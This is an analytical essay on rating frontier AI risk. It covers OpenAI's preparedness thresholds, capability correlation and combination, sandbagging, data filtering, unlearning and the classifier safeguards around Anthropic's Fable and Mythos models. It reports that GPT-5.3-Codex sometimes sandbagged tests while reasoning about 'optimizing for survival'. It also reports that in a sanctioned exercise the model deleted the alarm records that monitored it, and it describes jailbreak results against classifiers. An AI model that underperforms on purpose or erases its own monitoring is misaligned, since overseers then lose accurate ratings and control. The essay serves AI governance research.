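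The 2023 rules are harder to apply because OpenAI changed the definitions as well as the list. In 2023, a model could be critical for cyberattack if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI replaced this with "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. Astra has not been shown to meet the older standard. In one of OpenAI's tests, it broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in the company's own systems, while Sol broke into one.

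Under both versions, a model also qualifies as critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met when it announced the rating, though its plain-language summary resembles the condition about unknown flaws. If Astra met only that condition, it might have been rated high rather than critical for cyberattack under the 2023 version. It would certainly have been rated at least high, because it developed working attacks on hardened software without human help.

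The other domains are uncertain too. Astra's High rating for biology fits the old high level reasonably well, since both cover help for people with only basic training. But in 2023, a model could also be rated critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat, a condition OpenAI dropped in 2025. The old autonomy domain included a model's ability to copy itself and escape from the company's computers, which a self-improvement rating does not cover. Persuasion has no current rating.

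None of these gaps could bring L₀ below high, because one high domain is enough, so OpenAI would have had to harden its security under either reading. The gaps do affect whether L₀ was critical. If it was, OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks without an explicit instruction.

The published results do not show whether OpenAI could have released Astra under the 2023 rules. That depends on L₁, the rating with safeguards, which OpenAI no longer calculates. OpenAI would have had to retest the safeguarded model under the worst conditions it knew of and get medium or below in all four domains. For cyberattack, a medium rating would have allowed Astra to make attackers faster at their work, but not to develop valuable attacks on hardened targets for them. OpenAI might have met this limit partly by restricting the strongest functions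 to trusted users, which the 2023 rules mentioned as a possible safeguard.

Under the 2025 rules, each rating has its own consequences. Astra needs the High safeguards for biology and nothing extra for self-improvement. Because of its cyber rating, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

It is unclear whether OpenAI strictly followed the halt rule. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical ability, it listed stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Other work continued, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the threshold. The rule allowed this work only if the listed controls counted as a Critical standard; otherwise, all development should have stopped. OpenAI had set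 out a standard for High in the 2025 framework, with examples, but had only promised to specify one for Critical later.

### Whether OpenAI revised the rules first

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. This probably did not look urgent at the time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold for cyberattack as sounding extremely high, but Astra reached it about seventeen months later.

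Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. It described new requirements for isolating its models and monitoring them during training, and estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It promised to bring these measures together in a revised framework but gave no date.

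No revised version seems to have appeared before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The announcement of the Critical rating two days earlier used the 2025 definition and linked to the April 2025 update. The *Frontier Governance Framework* had left the older framework in force. OpenAI had stated an expectation in 2025 rather than a firm promise, so it did not clearly break a commitment. But it released its first Critical model under rules that set no standard for Critical models, and its own leaders decided what the standard would be.

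OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of assessment in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, full arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of a particular system. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. A safety case could address a whole training run, including dangers that no single domain covers, but somebody would still have to decide whether the argument was good enough.

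## When capabilities rise together or combine

An agency can add one file to a computer system without changing the others, but one training run may improve many of a model's abilities at once, and those abilities can interact. This causes three problems for a worst-case rating.

Capabilities can be related in three ways. The first is correlation, where models tend to improve in many domains together as they become more capable in general. The second is combination, where two abilities are more dangerous together than either is alone. The third is dependence, where one ability, such as failing tests on purpose, makes the ratings of all the others less certain.

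Correlation between capabilities is the least serious problem. It makes some domain ratings partly redundant, but the highest is still the correct overall rating. When capabilities combine, the highest rating can be too low even if every domain rating is correct. Dependence makes the domain ratings themselves unreliable.

### How far abilities rise together

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simultaneous progress in several dangerous domains. In 2023, the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, they were starting to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent, and they overtook PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems.

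The same pattern appears in ordinary tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests ranked models. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Tests of the same subject were only slightly more correlated (0.79) than tests of different subjects (0.68).

Statisticians use factor analysis to estimate how many separate abilities would explain such a pattern. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then look for hidden quantities, called factors, that would make scores on different tests rise and fall together. Coding and biology would each need their own factor if they were unrelated, but a single factor would be enough if one general ability drove both.

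Several analyses from 2026 find one dominant factor in models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used tests, and one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) covers twelve tests and 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, and the leading dimension accounts for 79 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a higher figure, 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five tests.

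Other analyses are more consistent with separate abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but that two more are larger than random data would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) made a similar comparison with random data and kept five factors.

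Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes only about half the variation in benchmark scores to the leading dimension. Models score highly on a second, weaker dimension if they are good at carrying out tasks on computers but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

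Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The sample was too small to establish that the share really fell, but a fall makes sense. An assessor comparing two models released in the same month should expect their strengths to differ more than the unadjusted figures suggest.

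### Whether dangerous abilities follow the pattern

These factor analyses mostly use tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding. The best direct evidence on dangerous knowledge is older. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' general capability with their scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Dangerous knowledge rose with general capability, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cyberattacks.

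Newer results are similar. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months and found that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge rose within every company's family of models. Ability scores are also still rising on SecureBio's public dashboard, which has more than a dozen measures of biological ability and safeguards.

But a single domain can move ahead of its trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. An estimate of its hacking ability based on its release date would have been much too low.

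Resistance to misuse follows general ability much less closely. Jin and colleagues measured each model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get around its refusals, and how usable its answers were once it complied. These measures correlated at only 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise finds that general capability is largely unrelated to a model's inclination to take unsafe actions.

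Correlation between capabilities therefore matters mainly when assessors rate models before considering safeguards. Two models with nearly identical abilities in biology and cyberattack could still need very different ratings once an assessor considers their safeguards.

### Why correlation does not make the maximum wrong

Taking the maximum rating does not require the domains to be independent. A model rated High for cyberattack and lower in every other domain is High overall, regardless of how strongly hacking and biology capabilities are correlated in other models.

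The more strongly two domains are correlated, the less a second test adds, but real correlations are too weak for one test to replace another. The average correlation between pairs of Zhu's tests was 0.79. At that level, predicting one score from another still leaves about 60 per cent of the error an assessor would make with no information. Such a prediction is useful for spotting a suspicious result, but it would be a poor reason to skip the biology test.

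Correlation also reduces the main cost of a high-water mark, which is that one dangerous part brings strict safeguards to all the others. Suppose there are three domains and 10 per cent of models are High in each:

| | Unrelated domains | Domains that always rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Models rated High overall | 27% | 10% |
| Average number of High domains in those models | 1.1 | 3 |

Real models fall somewhere between two extremes. If capabilities in the three domains are unrelated, most models rated High overall are High in only one domain, and a single strict baseline would add unnecessary safeguards in the other two. If capabilities always rise together, a model rated High overall needs the strict safeguards in all three.

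A model could cross several thresholds in one training run, so its developer may need biological filters, cyber monitoring and tighter security at the same time, which is difficult in practice. An agency rarely has to prepare for all its information types becoming sensitive at once.

It is not clear why abilities rise together, but Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything.

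Test scores would look much the same under either explanation, although Epoch AI counts Claude's distinctive strengths as slight evidence for the contingent one. A rating system has to allow for both. If the contingent explanation is right, a developer could break the pattern by spending heavily on hacking and little on anything else, and the correlations among past models would not predict it.

### Two abilities that complete a plan

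Suppose a harmful project has two steps, and someone without an AI model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each. One ability would raise the chance at the first step to 50 per cent, and another would do the same for the second. If success at one step doesn't affect the other, the chance of completing the project is the product of the two:

| Abilities the model has | First step | Second step | Whole project |
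|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Only the first | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the second | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a developer rates a model as dangerous if it gives someone at least a 10 per cent chance of completing the project. An assessor who considers each ability separately finds a 5 per cent chance for both, so the higher figure is also 5 per cent and the model passes. But the two abilities together give a 25 per cent chance. The same failure occurred with the duty rosters and hotel bills, which were harmless separately but could together identify an informant.

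Adding the effects wouldn't help either. Each ability alone adds four percentage points to the original 1 per cent, so the total would be 9 per cent, still below the threshold. The effects multiply because both steps have to succeed.

Combinations of capabilities matter most when both steps of a project are hard. If people could already complete the second step 90 per cent of the time, help with the first step alone would give them a 45 per cent chance of completing the whole project, and an ordinary domain rating would reveal the danger.

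Cyberattacks are a real example of this structure. Epoch AI explains that an attacker has to find a flaw and then develop a way to exploit it. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, while Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting them. A large improvement in one skill is more dangerous when the other is already available. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used the model, reported that it could also chain minor flaws into a serious attack.

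The abilities can be in different models, since someone could use one company's model for the first step and another company's for the second. That person could have a 25 per cent chance of success even if each company correctly reported a 5 per cent chance for its own model.

### Listing dangerous pairs

The simplest fix is to rate known dangerous pairs of abilities as well as single ones. In the two-step example, an assessor would rate the first ability, the second ability and the pair. The pair would get 25 per cent, so the maximum would be right.

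The list of combinations can grow quickly. OpenAI's 2025 framework names eight areas, three that the company tracks and five that it is researching. They form 247 combinations of two or more, including 28 pairs. Most are probably unimportant, so an assessor would rate only those that fit a plausible plan.

Assessing abilities in pairs can also miss a dangerous combination. If the project had three steps with the same chances, a model with one of the three relevant abilities would give a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a model with two would give 2.5 per cent, and a model with all three would give 12.5 per cent. Only a model with all three would exceed the 10 per cent threshold.

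In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework a concern about models that combine strong cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might get past the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. The company could then lose its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

That pair deserves attention because it threatens the safeguards for every other domain. But OpenAI's wording of it caused a dispute within a year.

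### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

Five days later, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). The group argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

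The accusation had legal weight because California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Violations can lead to large fines.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It acknowledged the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company was confident it had complied with the law.

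The critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

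The framework partly supports each side. OpenAI's phrase appears in the column that describes the risk, while the safeguards column next to it requires protection against misalignment at High cyber capability without mentioning autonomy. Under a separate table, long-range autonomy should lead to a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked domain. If autonomy were always necessary, the specific requirement for cyberattack would add little to that general rule.

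The critics' reading therefore seems to fit the text better. But the framework requires these safeguards for large-scale use inside OpenAI rather than for public release, so whether the company broke the rule also depends on how it was using the model internally.

The two readings may have been closer in practice than they sound. The framework lists a model's lack of autonomous ability as one possible argument that it would be safe even if misaligned. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could perhaps still have relied on the model's limited autonomy, but only by making that case as part of its safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, it needed those safeguards only if the model was autonomous enough.

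OpenAI also applied the burden of proof unevenly. It applied the cyber rating because it could not rule out High ability, but it treated autonomy as absent because its substitute tests had not shown it. The system card reports that the model's results in practice networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That is a weaker finding than long-range autonomy, but it makes treating autonomy as absent harder to defend.

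One of those results closely resembles the danger the pair poses. In an exercise about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that recorded the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. The testers had told the model to attack a practice network, so this showed ability rather than a tendency to escape oversight. After the testers fixed the mistake that had exposed the key, the model failed the exercise.

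A company that rates a pair of capabilities should state in advance what it will do if it can measure only one of them. The cautious default is to assume the unmeasured capability is present until there is good evidence against it.

### Adding a level when several domains are high

An assessor could count domains instead of naming combinations. The overall rating would be the highest domain rating, raised one level if two or more domains had reached it. In the two-step example, if a 5 per cent chance counted as moderate, a model with two moderate abilities would correctly be rated high overall.

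The rule treats every pair alike, so a model rated moderate at both chemistry and AI research would also be rated high, even if no plausible attack needed both. It would miss a combination of one dangerous ability with a lesser one, or with an ability that isn't on the list.

GPT-5.3-Codex shows how severe the effect could be. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and, purely as a precaution, for cyberattack. Counting the two High ratings together would have made it Critical overall and triggered OpenAI's rule on halting development. Nothing in the test results suggested that its biological and cyber abilities together created a Critical danger.

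Moving a model up a level when it has a second High domain is less useful if the domains are correlated. If 10 per cent of models are High in each of three unrelated domains, only about one in ten of the models rated High overall would move up. If the domains always rise together, every model rated High would move up, and the extra level would not distinguish between them. Counting High domains could still be a quick way to decide which models need a closer look for combinations of capabilities.

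### Rating whole threat scenarios

A better fix is to rate the model against scenarios, each covering a complete plan for causing harm. A scenario specifies who is using the model, what they are trying to do and which steps they need to complete. The assessor then judges how much the model would help that person carry out the whole plan.

OpenAI already does something like this within cybersecurity. It reviewed past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced ways to break into software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid detection. It now uses a separate test for each skill.

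GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Earlier models had failed at least one; GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended target. It concluded that assessors should judge cyber risk by whole attack campaigns instead of single actions.

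In effect, OpenAI takes a minimum within the domain and acts on the result as a possible High. A minimum is appropriate there because an attack that needs three skills is limited by the weakest one. A maximum is appropriate between different plans, because one workable plan is enough to cause harm. The two can go together in one formula:

L(D) = max over all s in S of [ min r(a), over all a in s ]

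Here D is the deployment, S is the list of scenarios, s is a scenario in S, and a is an ability that s requires. The rating r(a) measures how strong that ability is in the model, rather than how much harm it would cause by itself. This is still a high-water mark, but it applies to scenarios instead of domains.

The minimum can understate the risk if users have skills of their own. A criminal who is already good at avoiding detection needs the model for only the other two steps. A scenario about that criminal should therefore leave out detection avoidance, while one about a novice should include it.

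Some researchers would go further and estimate how much harm each scenario would cause on average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, with explicit models of how the harm would occur and how the developer releases the AI model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattack but reports important uncertainties in the numbers. For biology, one of the main gaps is expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage.

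Those gaps matter because errors multiply along a chain. In the two-step example, the model raised the chance of completing both steps to 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent threshold. If it actually raised the chance of success at each step to 30 per cent instead of 50, the chance of completing both would be 9 per cent, below the threshold. The steps also may not be independent. If the people who manage the first step can all manage the second, the chance of completing both could be as high as 50 per cent.

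The available measurements do not yet support much multiplication. Jin and colleagues measured three stages that a misuser would go through, but kept the results separate, as a profile, because the scales could not be meaningfully combined. The AI system they used to judge the models' responses gave scores 18 to 24 points higher, out of 100, than human experts did. It still ranked the responses mostly correctly, so they used its scores to compare models rather than to estimate absolute risk.

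A list of scenarios can leave out important risks, just as a list of domains can. It would be safest to keep the domain ratings, add the scenarios that experts consider plausible, and take the highest result. A missing or badly estimated scenario then could not lower the rating below the level set by the domains, while a good scenario could raise it. Developers with too little data to estimate probabilities could start with the simpler levels in the formula.

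### When a model can fail tests on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test, is not much of a threat by itself, because a wrong answer about virology hurts nobody. But an assessor who cannot tell deliberate failure from inability has less reason to trust any low rating.

A model's ability to sandbag belongs in the assessor's estimate of uncertainty for every other domain, rather than on the list as another domain. If it were listed separately, a model rated moderate at sandbagging and low at everything else would be rated moderate overall, even though one of the low ratings might really be high.

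It makes low scores weaker evidence of safety, but high scores remain good evidence of danger. A model can deliberately underperform on a hacking test, but it cannot break into a hardened browser without the skill to do so.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is High for biology. The test misses a High model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safer one 5 per cent of the time. After a score below the threshold, the chance that the model is High falls to about 8 per cent. If a High model also has a 25 per cent chance of failing on purpose, the same score lowers the chance only to about 15 per cent, nearly twice as high.

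Some evidence suggests that models sandbag without being instructed to. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. It reported that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain doing so. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The overall rate of covert behaviour was low.

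Testers can see refusals, so OpenAI can correct for them by counting them as right answers. The company cannot do this for deliberately wrong answers, because they look like ordinary mistakes.

One of OpenAI's responses to sandbagging, a "conservative upper bound" on the model's score, turns each rating into a range. If m(c) is the measured level in domain c and u(c) is the upper bound, the true overall rating is somewhere between

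max m(c) and max u(c), over all c in C

When a capability's level is uncertain, the cautious choice is to use the higher end of the range. If a model's measured levels are all low but testers cannot rule out High in biology, the assessor should rate the model High overall and record that the rating is based on the upper bound.

OpenAI gave no formula for the bound, but testers could estimate one from the correlation between abilities. If a model scores much lower in biology than its results in chemistry, coding and general science would predict, testers could suspect sandbagging and replace the biology score with the predicted score plus a margin for error.

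The margin would have to be wide. When Zhu predicted scores on tests of professional and computer-based work from the average of the other tests, the typical error was about 0.47 standard deviations of the scores across models. A margin of twice that error would put the upper bound nearly one standard deviation above the prediction. For a model expected to be average, that means assuming it might be better than about five-sixths of the others. Predictions for dangerous abilities could be more accurate than these or less accurate.

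This method also fails if the model deliberately underperforms on the tests used for the prediction, so assessors should base the prediction on abilities the model has little reason to hide, such as ordinary coding.

Upper bounds could eventually make the overall rating uninformative. If a model can sandbag undetected in every domain, and testers have no independent evidence of its limits, every upper bound may reach the top level. Testers would then rate the model Critical overall because they could not rule out that level of danger, and the rating would no longer show which dangers they had found.

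A model's ability to undermine safeguards makes a rating made after safeguards less reliable, much as sandbagging does for a rating made before them. OpenAI's framework includes a research category for this ability, which covers deceiving or colluding with the systems that monitor a model. If a model rated High or Critical can do this, OpenAI requires the argument for its safeguards to hold up anyway.

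Developers should therefore test for both abilities first. A developer that starts with biology and cyberattack, then discovers that the model can hide its abilities, will have to reconsider every low score.

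## Showing that a dangerous capability has been separated

A developer cannot move a model's hacking ability to another machine the way an agency can move an investigative file. It may still want a lower rating for a public chat assistant that keeps the ability out of users' reach, but to justify that rating it would have to show that users cannot get to the ability. Safety engineers have a rule for a similar problem, which arises when several functions share one computer.

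### The independence rule in safety engineering

IEC 61508 is an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as one that stops a factory press when someone reaches into it. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with level 4 requiring the most reliability. Under the final draft of the standard's second part (IEC, 1999), when functions share components, all the hardware and software must meet the requirements for the function with the highest level, unless the developer can show that the functions are "sufficiently independent".

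Suppose one processor runs both the press's emergency stop, which must meet level 3, and a low-oil buzzer, which would otherwise need to meet only level 1. A bug in the buzzer's program could freeze the processor, and then the press would not stop, so the buzzer's program has to meet level 3 too. If the buzzer had its own processor and power supply, the manufacturer might be able to build it to level 1.

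To establish independence, the developer has to show that a dependent failure, in which a fault in one part also disables the other, is unlikely enough for the highest level involved. The higher that level, the stronger the evidence has to be. During the design, the developer must also document how it achieved independence and why the method works.

Under IEC's approach, if a single fault could disable several functions at once, a higher level than any of them has individually may be appropriate. Assessors need to make a similar adjustment when two AI capabilities are more dangerous together than either is alone.

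For AI, the rule would keep a deployment at its model's worst rating until the developer proved that a lower one was justified. A dangerous capability would be sufficiently independent if users were very unlikely to reach it through anything the deployment allows them to do. This is harder to show than it is for the press, where a buzzer could freeze the processor only by accident, because people look for ways around AI safeguards and tell each other what they find.

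### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A language model learns much of its virology from documents, so a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. Software scans the text and removes passages that would help someone make a biological weapon, while keeping ordinary biology. If this works, no prompt can bring out the missing knowledge, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get it either.

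*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the strongest experiment on this method. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using different combinations of filtering and safeguards added after training. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models further on text related to biological threats. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what models with only the later safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering.

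The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Adding a search tool to a model with little knowledge of virology may therefore justify a higher rating.

The models were also far smaller than frontier models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites encouraging work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so applying this result to a frontier model means extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested.

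Filtering looks weaker in models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests biological models on modelling viral sequences and predicting virulence and the effects of mutations. In some cases, further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge. The researchers also found signs of potentially dangerous knowledge in the models' internal activity before retraining.

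The effect of Evo 2's filter is hard to judge because nobody has an otherwise identical model trained on the full data. Without that comparison, a good score after retraining might mean that the filter was weak, or that it still kept the model well below the score it would have reached without filtering.

Filtering training data could justify a lower rating for the weights themselves, as well as for a product built on them. A developer could reasonably lower a model's biology rating from High if that same model stayed below the threshold after experts retrained it with as much data and computing power as a likely attacker would have. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* would be a reasonable test of whether a model could withstand a small group, but a government could use much more data and computing power.

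The same approach is less promising for cyberattack. A developer can drop hacking manuals from the training data, but finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on the programming skill that customers pay for.

### Removing knowledge after training

A developer has to filter data before training, while unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. In one common approach, developers train the model further so that its internal processing of dangerous topics becomes useless while its processing of everything else stays the same. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and developers can repeat it when they discover a new danger.

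It is difficult to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only hidden it. A model may fail a virology test after unlearning because the knowledge is gone, or because the extra training blocked only the usual way of reaching it. Retraining can help to distinguish the two. Suppose a model that was never trained on the material needs 10,000 steps of training to pass the test, and the unlearned model needs 200. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model, since it is unlikely to have learned the subject from scratch so quickly.

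*Deep Ignorance* gives reason for caution. It tested safeguards, added after training, that disrupt a model's handling of dangerous topics in much the same way as unlearning does. They failed after less than a tenth of the retraining that the filtered models withstood.

Unlearning alone is therefore poor grounds for giving the weights a lower rating. It is more useful when the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers can send requests but cannot retrain it. Unlearning could then support a lower rating as one barrier among several, though the developer would have to reconsider the rating if it started letting customers train the model.

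A developer could also make two models, one with the dangerous capability for trusted users and one without it for the public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that can produce such a pair. This would be the closest AI equivalent to moving the investigative file, because the public model's weights would not contain the capability. The best-known pair of commercial models does not work this way.

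### Refusals and classifiers around Claude Fable 5

Most commercial safeguards leave the dangerous capability in the weights and limit what users can get from it. Developers can train the model to refuse some requests. They can also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can intervene when either looks dangerous.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request they flag, and the user is told.

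Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers, so the tests show only that they can recognise an undisguised cyberattack, which is necessary but not sufficient for a lower rating.

Other tests did involve evasion. According to SC Media, an automated attacker with 400 turns, which could go back and try again whenever it was blocked, succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful attack on more realistic ones. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, that each worked for a single task. It found no universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of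 harmful abilities, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests that were never dangerous, but legitimate users lose some of what the model can do. The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5's sessions on average, but at launch they sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

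Later versions have had drawbacks too. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 percentage points on tasks unrelated to cyberattack. Virologists and systems programmers notice the safeguards every day, though the average user may hardly notice them.

### How far classifiers can lower a rating

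When a weaker model answers the flagged requests, it sets a floor under the deployment's rating. For a domain c,

r(c) = max(f(c), g(c))

where f(c) is the level of the fallback model and g(c) is the level of help that users can still get from the stronger model by getting past the classifiers. If the stronger model is Critical for cyberattack, the fallback is High and nothing above High gets past the classifiers, the deployment is High.

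The evidence for Fable 5 roughly fits this pattern. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because classifiers detected those tasks and sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers the safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

A developer should account for the fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Such an attack doesn't reach the stronger model's abilities, but f(c) should still reflect what the fallback can do once its refusals have failed.

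The other term, g(c), became a political matter within three days of Fable's launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic then suspended both for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

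Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Several, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the classifiers failed but the deployment's rating should not have changed, because users gained nothing they couldn't get from the fallback. A jailbreak should raise the rating only when it provides help more dangerous than the fallback does.

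Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. Two of them concern what an attacker gains, and so bear on g(c): how far the jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily someone could find it, are mostly about likelihood and speed.

The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, so it shows that Anthropic closed one gap but gives little indication of how many others there are. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

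Evidence like this can support a lower rating for customers' misuse of a deployment that runs on the developer's computers, but it cannot lower the rating for theft of the model's weights. In the system card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and anyone who stole Fable's weights would have that unprotected model.

### Limiting access: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

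Anthropic's latest pair, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is again a single model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with test results, shows some of the difference between Mythos and Fable. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6 per cent, so the safeguards barely reduced performance there. For two cyber tests, the page gives only the Mythos scores, 76.3 and 89.6 per cent, which show the capability that the safeguards have to block. To rate Fable lower, a reviewer would also need its scores on the same cyber tests, preferably with skilled people trying to get past the classifiers.

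The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cyber requests in most applications, and the newer Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Fable's floor could therefore be lower for cyberattack than for biology. That difference is easy to record in a rating profile but not in a single overall rating.

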